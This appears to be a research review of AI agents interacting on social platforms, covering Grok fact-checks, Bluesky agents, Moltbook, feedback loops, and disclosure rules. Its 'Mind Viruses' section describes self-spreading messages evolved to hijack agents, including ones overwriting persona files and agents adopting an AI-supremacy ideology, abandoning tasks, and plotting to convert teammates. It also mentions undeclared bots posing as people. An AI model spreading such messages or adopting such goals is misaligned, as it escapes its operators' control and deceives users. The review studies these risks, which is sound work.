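Grok is the best-documented agent on a platform shared with people because its account is declared and its answers are public. *Grok in the Wild* (Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) counted more than 7.1 million posts calling on Grok in the last week of August 2025. Over three months, Grok answered about 62% of requests. In a sample of 41,735 English-language interactions, 51% involved a search for information and 21.7% a fact-check. Fact-checks were more common deep in threads, where users sometimes asked Grok to settle their disputes.

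Few people see Grok's answers. Half of the replies in this sample had 20 views or fewer after 48 hours, and Bobek and colleagues found a median of 44 views in the spring of 2025. Even so, Grok's answer is often the only fact-check a doubted post gets. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) examined 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok to verify in January and February 2026. Only 3.3% displayed a Community Note, a correction written and rated by X's users.

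It is less clear whether Grok's answers discourage further discussion. *@GROKSET* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) compared them with users' posts in the same threads, leaving out the opening posts, and found that Grok's posts received 8.3% fewer likes and 37.5% fewer replies. The figure for replies is probably misleading, because the researchers rebuilt each thread upwards from one of Grok's replies. Every user's post in that chain therefore had at least one reply, while the Grok reply at the end could have none. On the logarithmic scale they used, the difference between one reply and none is 0.69, which is larger than the gap they measured (0.47).

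The same method of rebuilding threads affects what these datasets can show about other agents. Migliarini and colleagues followed each post's reply ID to its parent until they reached the opening post or had passed 15 consecutive posts without a Grok reply. This recovers the conversation above Grok's reply but misses parallel branches, so the thread leaves out any answer AskPerplexity gave to the same post in another branch. When AskPerplexity appears higher up the same chain, the dataset counts it as a user.

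| Dataset | Starting point | What it keeps of a thread | Other bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bobek and colleagues | Grok's replies | The request, the answer and the post in question | Replies removed |
| Mei and colleagues | Grok's replies | At most four posts | Not separated from users |
| Migliarini and colleagues | Grok's replies | The chain above the reply | Counted as users |
| Wack and Warren | Requests to Grok | The request, the answer and the post in question | Not separated from users |

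Bobek and colleagues also removed threads that Grok had started.

*@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) collected 1,671,841 English-language requests for Grok or Perplexity to fact-check posts. On posts that both bots rated, their verdicts agreed 52.6% of the time, and 13.6% of the time one bot called a claim true that the other called false. These figures don't show whether either bot responded to the other. Some of the agreement could come from one bot reading the other's answer in the thread. A researcher could test this by comparing how often the bots agree when they answer in the same thread and when they answer in separate ones. No published study appears to have counted replies between the two.

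### When one bot's post sets off another

A cryptocurrency launch in March 2025 shows why the trigger matters. A user on X asked Grok to suggest a name for a token that could be launched through Bankr, a bot that creates tokens on request. Grok proposed DebtReliefBot (DRB). Bankless' *The Bankr $DRB Surge* (2025) reports that the user then launched the token through Bankr. ForkLog's *Bankr Developers Disable Token Creation for Grok* reports that 17 tokens resulted and that the developers stopped Bankr from responding to Grok's commands. Their decision suggests that Bankr had been able to act on Grok's posts directly.

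If the user gave the order, a person carried Grok's suggestion to Bankr. If Bankr acted on Grok's reply, it was an agent-to-agent interaction, although a person had started it. The reply IDs identify whose post Bankr answered, so they could show which happened for each token.

One agent account had already become famous through cryptocurrency. Truth Terminal, an X account that Andy Ayrey of New Zealand built around a language model, received $50,000 in bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen in 2024 and later promoted a token called GOAT. Its fame is good evidence of how people respond to an agent, but not of how agents respond to one another.

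### Extracting the exchanges from a mixed feed

To find agent-to-agent exchanges, a researcher can start from accounts whose status is known and work outwards:

1. List the known agents, using platform labels, statements in profiles, official bots such as Grok, and lists that operators keep. Record the evidence for each account and its date.
2. Collect what these accounts post, along with every post that replies to, mentions or quotes them. A collection that starts from an agent's replies leaves out approaches it ignored, which were 38% of the requests to Grok in Mei and colleagues' counts.
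3. Rebuild whole threads. Follow the reply IDs up to the opening post, then collect every branch below it. Leave a placeholder for each missing post.
4. Mark each participant as a known agent, an inferred agent or unknown. "Known" requires a credible declaration or confirmation from the operator, and "inferred" covers accounts that a detector or a coordination test has flagged. An account with no evidence either way is unknown, not human.
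5. Separate direct replies between agents from cases where a person passed something on, and from threads where two agents merely appeared. Record which post triggered each agent, if this is visible.
6. Count the exchanges under each assumption about the inferred and unknown accounts.

On X, all posts in a thread share a conversation ID, which helps researchers find the thread's other branches. Researchers need to collect posts quickly, because 15% of the Grok replies that Mei and colleagues had collected were unavailable 48 hours later. For most of the missing replies the team checked, the user's request had disappeared too.

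Suppose a researcher collects 10,000 replies. Forty are between two known agents, 80 between a known and an inferred agent, and 30 between two inferred agents. Another 2,000 are between a known agent and an unknown account, 350 between an inferred agent and an unknown account, and 7,500 between two unknown accounts.

| Assumption | Agent-to-agent replies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Only known agents are agents | 40 | 0.4% |
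| 60% of inferred agents are agents too | 99 | 1.0% |
| 60% of inferred agents and 2% of unknown accounts are agents | 146 | 1.5% |
| All inferred agents are agents, but no unknown accounts are | 150 | 1.5% |

These calculations assume that an account's status doesn't affect whom it talks to, which is doubtful, but they still show where further checking would help most. Of the 47 replies that the third row adds to the second, 40 are between a known agent and an unknown account, and only seven are between two undeclared agents, whether inferred or unknown. The researcher should therefore investigate a random sample of the accounts that talk to known agents.

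The 60% figure should come from checking inferred accounts in the same data. Treating every unknown account as an agent gives an uninformative upper limit of 100%.

### Declared agents on Bluesky

Bluesky has a small group of declared agents that talk to one another, and some of them leave unusually good records. *AI Agents on (in?) the Atmosphere* (Swift, 2026) surveys these agents and describes several with written personas, editable memories, and timers that make them review recent events. Tim Kellogg's agent, Strix, wakes every two hours and runs experiments on other language models overnight. It keeps its memory in files tracked by git, which saves earlier versions. If its operator shared that history, a researcher could compare Strix's memory before and after it met another agent.

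Void is better documented. Its builder, Cameron Pfiffer, works at Letta, a company that provides software for agents with lasting memory. Void wrote the instructions published with its code (*void*), which describe three kinds of memory: a short core that is always available, a searchable record of past conversations, and an archive. Void must save an archive entry whenever it posts (Cameron, 2026, *ATProtocol is good infrastructure for AI collective intelligence*). It publishes its memories, its calls to other software and its model's reasoning text for anyone to read.

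These records can show more than the thread does. If another agent's claim appears in Void's archive and then in a later post, the archive documents one step in how the claim reached that post. The reasoning text is weaker evidence of why Void replied, because a model's explanation of a decision can be plausible without describing what caused it.

Cameron reports several encounters between Void and other agents. Void and an agent called Herald kept parallel accounts of "Void Astral Credits", a joke currency for contributions to the network, so that each could check the other's totals. A person, Jo Wynter, had developed the scheme with Herald, so the cooperation was not entirely the agents' own idea. Void's reasoning text also described attempts to train a newer agent, Grunk, which Cameron had not asked it to do. Void argued with another agent, trained to resemble Microsoft's early chatbot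 persona Sydney, but stopped after a few exchanges because it judged the other agent's posts to be poor.

Void's settings could also end a conversation. Its operator can list accounts, such as other bots, that Void should answer only 10% of the time. If a listed agent contacts Void and answers every reply, and Void makes a separate random choice each time, Void will send an average of 0.11 replies, with a 1% chance of sending two or more. Someone reading only the thread might conclude that Void had lost interest, so researchers studying these agents need their settings as well as their posts.

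Most of what is known about these agents comes from their builders. Cameron runs about six of them, works for the company whose software most of them use, and chose which encounters to describe. Cameron's article contains errors that the public record could correct. It says that Void has run since early 2024 but that its builder has been running agents on Bluesky for only about seven months, and it gives Void's post count as both "30k+" and 38,000. Swift is an outside observer but relies partly on the creators' descriptions. Cameron estimates that the group has only "tens of agents", so a researcher could check every public exchange in it.

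### An unlabelled cluster

In May 2026, a Bluesky user reported a group of accounts that seemed to be AI bots pretending to be friends. One presented itself as a nurse with a cat, and another as a father who shared custody of his children and liked hiking. They chatted with one another about everyday matters, and none carried a bot label. One account sold books on Amazon that were reportedly AI-generated, which suggested that the other accounts were there to make the books' author look popular.

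This would be a clear case of undeclared agents talking among themselves, but the evidence is weak. The fullest account comes from astral100, an AI agent that studies bots on Bluesky and relays the user's report. It discloses that it is developing a tool to label accounts by their behaviour and so has an interest in showing that voluntary labels don't work. The visible evidence is mainly flaws in the pictures, including misshapen utensils and an empty nurse's uniform sitting upright. Those flaws suggest that someone used an image generator, but they don't show that a language model wrote the posts or that software published them. One person could be writing for all the accounts, or several people could be playing characters.

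Bluesky's public data allow better tests. A researcher could compare the suspected accounts' posting times, likes and follows with those of equally active accounts, and check whether the suspected accounts all become inactive at the same time. A positive result would support common control, but telling an agent from a person with several accounts would still require the operator's records or a confession. Without either, these accounts should count as inferred agents at most.

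Similar behaviour also doesn't prove common ownership. Willison's *A polite disagreement bot ring is flooding Bluesky* describes bots that replied to strangers in December 2024 to say they "respectfully disagree", apparently to draw them into arguments. One observer thought a toolmaker was testing software to rent out. If so, later customers could run bots that behaved alike without knowing of one another.

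### How much of a platform do language models run?

There appears to be no reliable estimate for 2026 of the share of all accounts on X, Reddit or Bluesky that language models run, or of the share of posts they write. The available figures cover narrower groups and differ partly because they count different things.

Agents' measured share of a platform can vary widely depending on whether a study counts accounts, posts or views. On a hypothetical site with 100 agents that each post 50 times a day and 9,900 people who each post once a day, agents are 1% of the accounts but write 34% of the posts. If each agent post gets 20 views and each human post gets 500, agents' posts get 2% of the views.

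Even for a declared agent, estimates of how often people ask for fact-checks depend on the method. Fact-checks made up 7.6% of interactions with Grok and Perplexity according to Renault and colleagues, 17.8% of requests to Grok according to Bobek and colleagues, and 21.7% according to Mei and colleagues. The studies covered different months and languages and defined a fact-check differently. The count by Renault and colleagues has also varied between versions. Indicator reported almost 1.4 million requests, the team's February abstract gives 1.67 million, and Wack and Warren cite 1.56 million.

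Counting posts by declared agents can give a minimum for agent activity on a platform. RTÉ found that Grok was mentioned an average of 1.27 million times a day in early 2026. If Grok still answered 62% of those mentions, it published nearly 790,000 replies a day. But some mentions may not be requests, and calculating Grok's share of all posts on X would require the total for the same days.

The share is easier to measure in Community Notes, because X has officially admitted AI contributors since September 2025. Indicator found that they wrote 11% of the notes rated helpful that December and about 18% in the first weeks of January. Their share could rise this much even if they wrote no more helpful notes than before, for example if they kept producing 11 while the number from human contributors fell from 89 to 50. Indicator describes the programme as in gentle decline, so a study of this trend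 should report the number of notes as well as the percentage.

A count of labelled accounts misses undeclared agents, and any estimate of their number depends on a detector's error rate. Astral100 says that about 59% of the agents it has tracked on Bluesky use the bot label. Dividing the number of labelled accounts by 0.59 would give a sound estimate of the total only if astral100 were as likely to find an undeclared agent as a labelled one.

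## Testing whether agents reinforce one another

Counting the agents on a platform doesn't show whether they influence one another. When Tomas's agent repeated the figure of 40 lost stalls in another thread, that was influence. This influence becomes a feedback loop only if the repetition makes further repetitions more likely, for example because a third agent reads the figure and repeats it too.

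### Four routes from output back to input

The quickest feedback loop is through replies. An agent's model receives the thread as part of its input, which makes its reply more likely to contain similar words, claims and tone. That reply then becomes part of the next agent's input. The loop stops when nobody answers, as usually happens on Moltbook.

A memory file can carry an idea much further. An agent saves something it has read, finds it again in a later session, and writes about it where other agents can read and save it. The idea can last for weeks this way, even if the agents have no conversations during that time.

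Agents can reinforce a post by upvoting it, even if none of them repeats it. The platform then shows the post to more agents, some of whom upvote it too.

The slowest loop runs through training data. A company collects public posts and trains a new model on them, operators switch their agents to that model, and the agents write the posts that the company collects next.

| Loop | What carries the output back | Time per round | Evidence so far |
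|---|---|---|---|
| Replies | The thread or page that the agent reads | Seconds to hours | Observed in public, on a wiki |
| Memory | A file that the agent reads in a later session | Hours to weeks | Shown in the laboratory |
| Votes and ranking | The order of the feed | Minutes to days | Shown in the laboratory |
| Training data | A later model | Months | Shown in the laboratory for models trained on their own output; only modelled for social platforms |

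### Similar posts without influence

The main error in this field is treating similarity between agents as evidence of influence. Agents that run on the same model, or whose operators copied the same persona file, will write alike even if they never interact. Using different models doesn't remove the problem. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (Lai, Woemmel and colleagues, 2026) cites research on more than 70 language models that found the models' outputs far more alike than texts by different people.

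Suppose 100 agents read a post that calls the old bridge "a lifeline for small traders", and 36 of them later use the phrase. Suppose also that 30 of 100 similar agents that never saw the post use the phrase, because their model tends to produce it whenever a market is in trouble. Copying from the post then accounts for only about six of the 36 uses, and even those could easily be due to chance. A researcher would need about 960 agents in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small.

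An unusual detail is much more informative. If six of the 100 readers and none of the others repeat the figure of 40 stalls, chance alone would produce such an uneven split only about 3% of the time.

Chirper.ai, the agent network from 2023, has a similar problem. Accounts that interact there may resemble each other because one influenced the other, or because similar accounts found each other. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) found that agents' posts became less similar to their backstories over time and attributed this to interaction. But this finding doesn't show what the posts became more similar to.

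Each Moltbook agent's posts and comments also become more alike over time. Lai and colleagues studied 30,076 regularly active agents between January and June 2026 and measured the average distance in meaning between the posts and comments each agent wrote in a week. Two unrelated posts by different Reddit users are about 0.89 apart on this scale. The average was 0.49 for Moltbook agents and 0.79 for Reddit users. The Moltbook average fell by 0.013 a week during an agent's first four weeks, while the Reddit average didn't fall.

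This is weak evidence that agents make each other more alike. The distance between an agent's posts and the most similar posts by other agents fell by only 0.0024 a week, and only 45% of agents with at least four weeks of data moved closer to their peers at all. An agent's posts can become less varied without influence from other agents if its instructions never change or if it keeps returning to old subjects because of its notes. Operators also intervene. Of 53 owners who answered a survey, about 94% had changed their agent's setup, and about two-thirds did so at least weekly.

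### Evidence that can separate the two

An exposure record lists which posts each agent received and when, so a researcher can compare agents that saw a post with agents that didn't. Li, Han and Zhang (2026) point out in *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* that outsiders currently can't log what an agent was shown on Moltbook. Operators could supply these records for their own agents. Even then, a difference between the two groups may not be due to the post, because an agent that chooses what to read may choose subjects it would have written about anyway.

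Random assignment removes that choice. A researcher could write 50 posts about the bridge, toss a coin to decide whether each post uses "the iron bridge" or "the 1931 bridge", and count how often each name appears in the replies. If both names are accurate, the test misleads nobody. The model's tendency to use one name affects both groups equally.

Researchers have run experiments on mixed platforms before. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) gave Reddit users symbolic awards from accounts that appeared to belong to people or to bots, and varied the reason given for the award. The awards encouraged users to communicate directly, but the results suggest that users may be fairly resistant to such simple manipulation. Because the recipients were ordinary users, the study's design is more useful here than its results.

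A researcher could also adapt the permutation test that Li, Li and Zhou used for votes, shuffling which agents saw a post instead of shuffling scores. The shuffle would be limited to agents that use the same model and were active in the same submolt at the same hour. Shuffling across the whole site would also break up similarities that come from a common origin, and the test would then count those similarities as influence.

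Outages can also help test influence. Moltbook's shutdown in February is a poor test because it stopped every agent at once. An outage at one model company would be better because only its customers' agents would stop posting. If the other agents then stopped using a phrase that the silent agents had been spreading, their use of it probably depended on those agents. This test works best where the feed shows only new posts, since agents could otherwise still pick up the phrase from the silent agents' old posts.

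### Copying from the page

The best public evidence that agents copy one another comes from the wiki where OpenAI's test agents helped one another in June 2026. An agent there could see only the page it was editing and the list of recent edits. The server kept the history of both, so De Marzo and colleagues could reconstruct what an agent could have seen before each edit.

They studied 17 pairs of competing forms, such as "R4" and "#4" for the fourth question in a test. The more of the page's examples used a form, the more likely the next agent was to use it. If ρ is the share of examples on the page that use form A, the probability that the agent writes A is

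μ_A + (1 − μ_A − μ_B)ρ,

where μ_A and μ_B are the probabilities that it writes A or B out of habit, whatever the page shows. The two habits added up to 0.09 on average for names that agents had coined on the wiki, and to 0.28 for typographic choices such as capital letters. In this model, agents therefore copied the page about 91% of the time for coined names and 72% of the time for typography. When the page and the recent edits favoured different forms, agents followed the page 72% of the time.

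The habits are an estimate of what the agents had in common from the start, but may miss some of it. Each page belonged to one task, so the agents writing on it had received the same question and could have taken some of their vocabulary from that question.

This matters even more for the finding that agents chose pages in proportion to each page's share of the last 100 edits. Agents with the same task arrived at about the same time, so if each had looked for its own task's page, the same pattern would have appeared without any copying. The coined names are stronger evidence, because agents are unlikely to have brought those with them. The server recorded only the agents' edits, so what they read is also unknown.

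Usman and Williamson (2026), in *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*, controlled what agents saw. In each of 448 trials, 12 agents with different personas discussed a policy question for six rounds. In one condition, the agents saw only the topic. In another, they also saw five posts from the previous round, ranked by the other agents' likes. Both conditions used the same models, topics and random seeds, so a common origin can't explain a difference between their results.

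The feed made the agents' final posts slightly more similar in wording, by 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1 for the four main models and by 0.011 for three larger ones. To test whether chance could explain the increase, Usman and Williamson treated each matched set of trials as one observation and randomly reversed the signs of the differences a million times. For the main models, about one in 10,000 of these reversals gave a difference as large as the observed one.

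The effect on opinions was less consistent across models. Usman and Williamson also found that four accounts pushing an argument weren't reliably more persuasive than one when the other agents saw the same number of these posts. Much of a larger network's influence may therefore come from its reach. The experiment can't show whether the posts themselves or their ranking made the wording more alike. Testing this would require another condition with the same feed in random order.

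### What remains when the instigators leave

A reinforcement loop should continue after whatever started it is removed. To test this, He and colleagues withdrew the 80 coordinated agents partway through their simulated debate on abortion. Removing the agents after 10 rounds left opposition only 1 percentage point above its level in runs without them. Removing them after 30 rounds left it 5.5 points higher at the end, 20 rounds later. By then, only the simulated people could have been maintaining the shift.

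The size of that lasting effect is uncertain. The paper describes removing the agents after 30 rounds as equivalent to keeping them until the end, but keeping them had raised opposition by 12.5 points in the main experiment. Reach also had a large effect. In a separate group of 50 simulated people, a single agent whose posts everyone could see raised opposition from 10.4% to 42.9%. 80 agents among 200 had a far smaller effect, so the results probably depend heavily on how the simulation distributes posts.

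Agents can also settle on a convention when no answer is better than another. Researchers study this with naming games, in which pairs of agents try to choose the same name for something. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Flint Ashery and colleagues in which populations of language models developed shared conventions without being told to. The populations also developed collective biases, and a committed minority could switch everyone to a different convention. Such a switch is better evidence of influence than the initial agreement, because agents running the same model may favour the same name from the start.

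When agents run on different models, some have more influence than others. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) mixed models from seven families in naming games and found that the stronger model's convention took over. It attributes this to models repeating whatever most of their memory contains, which larger models do more firmly. A popular strong model could therefore spread its habits to agents that don't run on it, which would make it even harder to tell whether agents behave alike because they influenced one another or because they share a model.

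### Messages written to be passed on

The figure of 40 stalls spreads only if agents happen to repeat it. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that come with a request to pass them on. They define a mind virus as an idea or goal that an agent adopts and then spreads to others. To find effective versions, they had a language model rewrite candidate messages over several generations and kept those that spread best.

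In the first experiment, teams of six agents worked on a programming project for 30 turns each. One agent had instructions to promote one of four ideas and could only send private messages. The other five began with ordinary tasks, and each had its own memory file. Two of the ideas, the welfare of whales and the welfare of AI systems, were classed as benign. The other two, the supremacy of one country and the supremacy of AI over people, were classed as harmful.

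At the end, the researchers warned the five agents that their context was about to be erased and gave them one more turn to save what was important. A language model then scored each memory file from 0 to 3. Only a 3, which meant the file clearly advocated the idea, counted as adoption. A memory file is better evidence than a friendly reply, because an agent may agree out of politeness. But the warning may have led agents to save things they wouldn't normally keep.

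The benign ideas spread among agents on nearly all the models tested. The idea of AI supremacy spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Some agents that adopted a harmful idea abandoned their work, and some discussed how to convert or exclude teammates who hadn't adopted it. Seriously harmful actions were rare. Adoption was much lower when the first agent could contact only one teammate and had to rely on that teammate to reach the rest.

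A second experiment tested longer chains. All agents started with OpenClaw's default persona file, SOUL.md, which they could edit. Two agents met, exchanged messages for up to ten turns each, and had their context erased. Each agent that had adopted the message then met new agents. Some messages survived ten successive meetings, although their content often changed as agents restated it in their own words. In some chains, the original ideology faded but the request to pass something on remained, so a search for the original wording would miss those chains.

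Agents were much more likely to pass the message on if they had saved it in SOUL.md. In tests of messages that asked agents to carry out a particular action, an agent that had saved the message there passed it on successfully in 55% of its meetings, compared with 17% for an agent that had saved it elsewhere. Most of the failures in the second group happened because the agent never brought the subject up. The model receives SOUL.md in every session, but it has to open other files and decide that they matter.

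Resistance varied between models in this experiment too. Harmful ideologies didn't spread among Haiku 4.5 agents, but requests for specific actions did, including some harmful ones. Sonnet 4.6 refused to pass on any of these requests. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible to them as Haiku 4.5, so a more capable model isn't necessarily more resistant. Agents without a task or a defined persona were the easiest to influence.

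A short warning in SOUL.md gave almost total protection. It described self-spreading messages and told the agent not to comply with them. Papadopoulos and colleagues then evolved more than 150 messages to overcome the warning in Haiku 4.5, and none spread beyond one hop. Some warned agents persuaded the sender to remove the message from its own files. But the researchers tested the warning only in the paired meetings. Nearly all their messages also contained an explicit request to spread them, which is what the warning describes, so a subtler message might still get through.

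These messages spread less easily on social feeds. Using the same method on a private copy of Moltbook, the researchers found none that could spread through posts alone. Agents trusted posts less than direct messages, unrelated posts competed for their attention, and agents that reposted a message usually weakened it. One message spread moderately well among Gemini 3 Flash agents, but only after the researchers combined it with a script that overwrote the reading agent's SOUL.md, much as an ordinary computer virus might.

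### The search for a chain on Moltbook

Papadopoulos and colleagues then looked for real cases in 1.4 million Moltbook posts from before 18 March 2026. They removed the posts about one heavily promoted token, which left about 700,000, and searched these for phrases about reposting, editing persona files or ignoring instructions. A language model narrowed the 35,000 matches to about 2,000 posts that seemed designed to spread, written by some 400 authors. The researchers then searched for other posts with the same links, the same runs of ten words or a similar meaning.

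The most prominent case was a chain message inviting agents to post in a particular submolt, with instructions to add the full invitation to all their future posts and save this rule in their memory. Seven bots posted the great majority of the copies. They all posted at the same steady rate and were probably run by one operator. Some other agents reposted the message, but the reposts ended soon after the seven bots stopped. The researchers found no sign of a second hop, in which an agent picks up the message from a reposter and passes it on.

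A message promoting Crustafarianism, the crustacean-themed religion, was a partial exception. One agent wrote most of the posts, but others kept posting it briefly after that agent slowed down. Since the religion was famous by then, some operators may have heard about it elsewhere and told their agents to join in.

The search could have missed some chains. It began with explicit phrases, so it would have missed subtle messages, and it couldn't show what agents saved without posting. A second hop would also have been hard to recognise while the seven bots were active, because a reposter could have seen the message in a bot's post or in someone else's.

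### When a message can keep spreading

Whether a message can spread without its promoters depends on how many agents read each copy and what share of them repost it. Multiplying the two gives R, the average number of new copies that each copy produces. If 40 agents read each post and 1% repost it, R is 40 × 0.01 = 0.4. The first post leads to 0.4 more on average, those lead to 0.16, and so on. The average size of the whole cascade, including the first post, is

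1 + 0.4 + 0.4² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 1.7 posts.

If 3% repost it, R is 1.2, and the cascade can grow until it runs out of agents that haven't seen the message. Growth isn't certain, because the first few readers may all ignore the message. With these numbers, about two-thirds of cascades that start from a single post would still die out.

The threshold is R = 1, which for 40 readers means a repost rate of 2.5%. Papadopoulos and colleagues give the same rule for meetings. A message tends to spread exponentially if each agent meets more than 1/p others, where p is the chance of passing it on in one meeting. At the 55% they measured for messages saved in SOUL.md, two new contacts per agent would be enough. But agents in that experiment had one partner and often no other task, so 55% is a poor estimate of how often agents repost something from a feed.

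A researcher can also estimate R from a cascade that has ended. If R is below 1, N posts by the original promoters lead to about N / (1 − R) posts in total, so R is roughly the share of copies that other accounts wrote. If the seven bots wrote 90% of the copies of the Moltbook chain message, R was about 0.1, or lower if some of the other accounts posted on their operators' orders. With an R of 0.1, only about one copy in 100 would come from a second or later hop, so it isn't surprising that the search found none.

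Ranking can push a message over the threshold without making it more persuasive. Even if only 1% of readers repost it, the message can grow once each copy has more than 100 readers, as it might at the top of the feed.

### Votes and the order of the feed

Position in the feed seems to strongly affect what agents read. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) simulated a feed modelled on Moltbook and varied the likes and the position of its 48 items separately. Agents chose almost exclusively from the first few positions.

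Hashemi and colleagues tested whether popularity reinforces itself by running the same process many times with 13 models. They based the design on a 2006 study of people choosing music. Each agent saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. In one "world", 1,440 agents chose independently. In eight others, 720 agents each saw how many recommendations every song had received from earlier agents in their world. Eight more worlds also listed the songs in order of popularity.

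The independent world shows what a model prefers by itself, and the parallel worlds separate this shared taste from feedback. A song's success varied much more between worlds when agents could see earlier recommendations. If agents agreed only because they had the same taste, the same songs would do equally well in every world. In the worlds with ordered lists, a song's share among the first 30 agents predicted its later popularity better than its share in the independent world did. This was true of all 13 models.

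Hashemi and colleagues measured how far each world departed from independent choice with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ),

where pᵢ is a song's share of recommendations in that world and qᵢ is its share in the independent world. For example, if two songs split the recommendations evenly when agents choose alone but 80 to 20 when they see the counts, D is 0.19. The models' average divergence was about four times that of people with ordered lists and nine times with counts alone. This comparison is rough, because the people listened to songs and downloaded them, while the agents read lyrics. More capable models generally diverged less, and GPT-5 came close to the human figure with ordered lists.

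The way agents vote can also stop them from reinforcing one another. In *Bias Cascade* (2026), 12 simulated readers could upvote, downvote or ignore a comment that started with a score of +1, 0 or −1. All 12 upvoted it whatever the starting score, so the first vote had no effect on later ones. These readers gave up nothing by upvoting, whereas the agents in the song experiment could choose only four of 48 songs. Popularity may therefore affect what agents choose to read more than how they vote on it.

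A preference for machine-written text could strengthen this loop on mixed platforms. In a 2025 experiment by Laurito and colleagues, language models and people chose between human-written and model-written descriptions of products, scientific papers and films. The models picked the model-written descriptions more often than people did. If agents vote in the same way, they will tend to push other agents' posts up the feed, but an experiment with descriptions can't show that agents vote this way.

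Recommendation algorithms might add to the concentration. Li, Han and Zhang tested nine methods for predicting which new submolts an agent would post or comment in, using nine weeks of Moltbook data to predict the tenth. On average, a list of the ten most popular submolts contained 2.3% of the new ones an agent went on to use. The best method for lists of ten, which used overlaps between submolts' members, found 2.4%, no real improvement. Methods designed to learn each agent's tastes found only 0.6% to 1.5%, and they did worse than the popularity list even for agents with long histories. Predictions based on agents' profile descriptions found only 0.1%.

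When Li, Han and Zhang gave more weight to activity that had earned karma, the accuracy of the two best methods more than doubled. A platform that relied on these predictions would send most agents to the same few submolts and make those even more popular. But the study only predicted past behaviour and never changed what an agent saw, so it doesn't show that this feedback loop occurs. Agents may have gone to popular submolts because Moltbook already displayed them prominently, and weighting by karma may have improved accuracy only by filtering out spam.

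### Agents' posts as training data

In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that language models got worse when each was trained on the output of the one before. In this process, which they called model collapse, rare material disappears first. Suppose one post in 1,000 is about old bridges, and each new model learns from 1,000 posts by its predecessor. The chance that none of those posts is about old bridges is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, about 37%. In this simplified picture, a model that has never seen the subject can't write about it, so the next model won't learn it either.

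In the same year, Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied that developers usually add new data to what they already have instead of replacing it. When they kept the original human text and added each model's output to it, the collapse didn't occur. In the example, the human post about bridges would stay in the collection, and every later model could learn from it.

The dispute continues partly because "collapse" has more than one meaning. Lai and colleagues cite a proof by Dohmatob and colleagues that even a tiny fraction of synthetic data can cause "strong model collapse". There, collapse means that adding more data stops improving the model. This is compatible with the finding by Gerstgrasser and colleagues that errors don't keep growing from one generation to the next.

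Human input can also preserve variety when no training takes place. Lai and colleagues describe an experiment by Shiiku and colleagues with 879 people, in which AI-only networks started out creative but lost diversity over successive rounds, while networks that mixed people and AI stayed diverse. The narrowing that Lai and colleagues found on Moltbook probably also happened without training, because it appeared within an agent's first four weeks, too soon for a new model to have been trained on that agent's posts.

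Agents' posts on X could be used to train a later model, because X allows its posts to be used to train Grok, and Grok publishes hundreds of thousands of replies there every day. Outsiders can't see how many of those replies X keeps in the training data, or how much human text it mixes with them.

A developer could measure the effect by training two models on the same data, adding agents' posts for one and an equal amount of human text for the other, and comparing how often each uses phrases that are common among agents. Without the added human text, a difference might come only from the amount of data. Researchers could try a smaller version with an open model and the public Moltbook datasets.

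## Using and judging disclosure labels, platform rules and laws

Researchers use detectors, timing rules and coordination tests to infer facts that an account's operator already knows, such as whether software runs the account and who set it up. Platforms and legislators have begun to require operators to disclose some of these facts, which saves researchers a lot of this work when operators comply. But labels can mislead when some operators don't comply, because readers may assume that an unlabeled account belongs to a person.

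### Four kinds of disclosure

An account label marks a whole account as automated, while a content label marks a particular post as made with AI. Some platforms instead ask for proof that a person is present, such as a face scan, and some require automated accounts to name the operator responsible for them.

In the invented thread about the old bridge, an account label would give the same mark to Mara's agent, Tomas's agent and the BridgeCount script. But Mara told her agent to post, Tomas's agent posted by itself, and BridgeCount doesn't use a language model. A content label would mark Ines's objection, because she had a chatbot polish it, but not BridgeCount's posts. Mara and Tomas could each pass a check that they are human and then leave their agents to post.

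| Disclosure | What a reader learns | What a researcher gains | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account label | Software runs the account, at least partly | A list of declared automated accounts | Whether a language model writes the posts, and who decided on each one |
| Content label | AI helped to make this post | Examples of declared or suspected AI content | Whether the account is automated |
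| Proof of a person | Someone passed a check at some point | Evidence that a person has access to the account | Who or what has written the posts since |
| Named operator | Whom to complain to | Someone to ask for logs, and a way to group accounts by owner | Whether the operator ordered a given post |

A badge on an account doesn't always prove that a person runs it. When the European Commission fined X in December 2025, it found that the blue checkmark deceived users because anyone could buy one without X meaningfully checking who was behind the account.

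### Platform rules in December 2026

| Platform | Account label | Main rule on automation | Consequence of a missing label |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | "Automated" | AI-written replies need X's written approval | Possible suspension |
| Reddit | [App] | Reddit permits some automation and removes spam | Possible check for a person, then restrictions |
| Bluesky | Automation label, since March 2026 | No automated interactions that notify users (January text) | No specific penalty known |
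| Mastodon | "Automated" | Each server sets its own | Depends on the server |
| Meta | Label for AI-generated profiles | AI-generated profiles and content should carry labels | Reduced reach |

X has the most detailed rules. Its *Developer Guidelines* require every bot that uses the API to turn on the "Automated" label, name its operator in its bio and link to an account that a person manages. The label also shows readers which account manages the bot, according to X's *About automated account labels*. Researchers can use these links to group declared bots by operator before running a statistical test.

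X's *Automation rules*, updated in April 2026, require bots that write replies with AI to get X's explicit written approval before they start. An approved bot may reply only to people who have shown that they want to hear from it, and only once each time they contact it. X also bans automated likes, so agents that a researcher finds liking one another's posts are probably breaking the rules, and X may have removed similar agents before the researcher looked.

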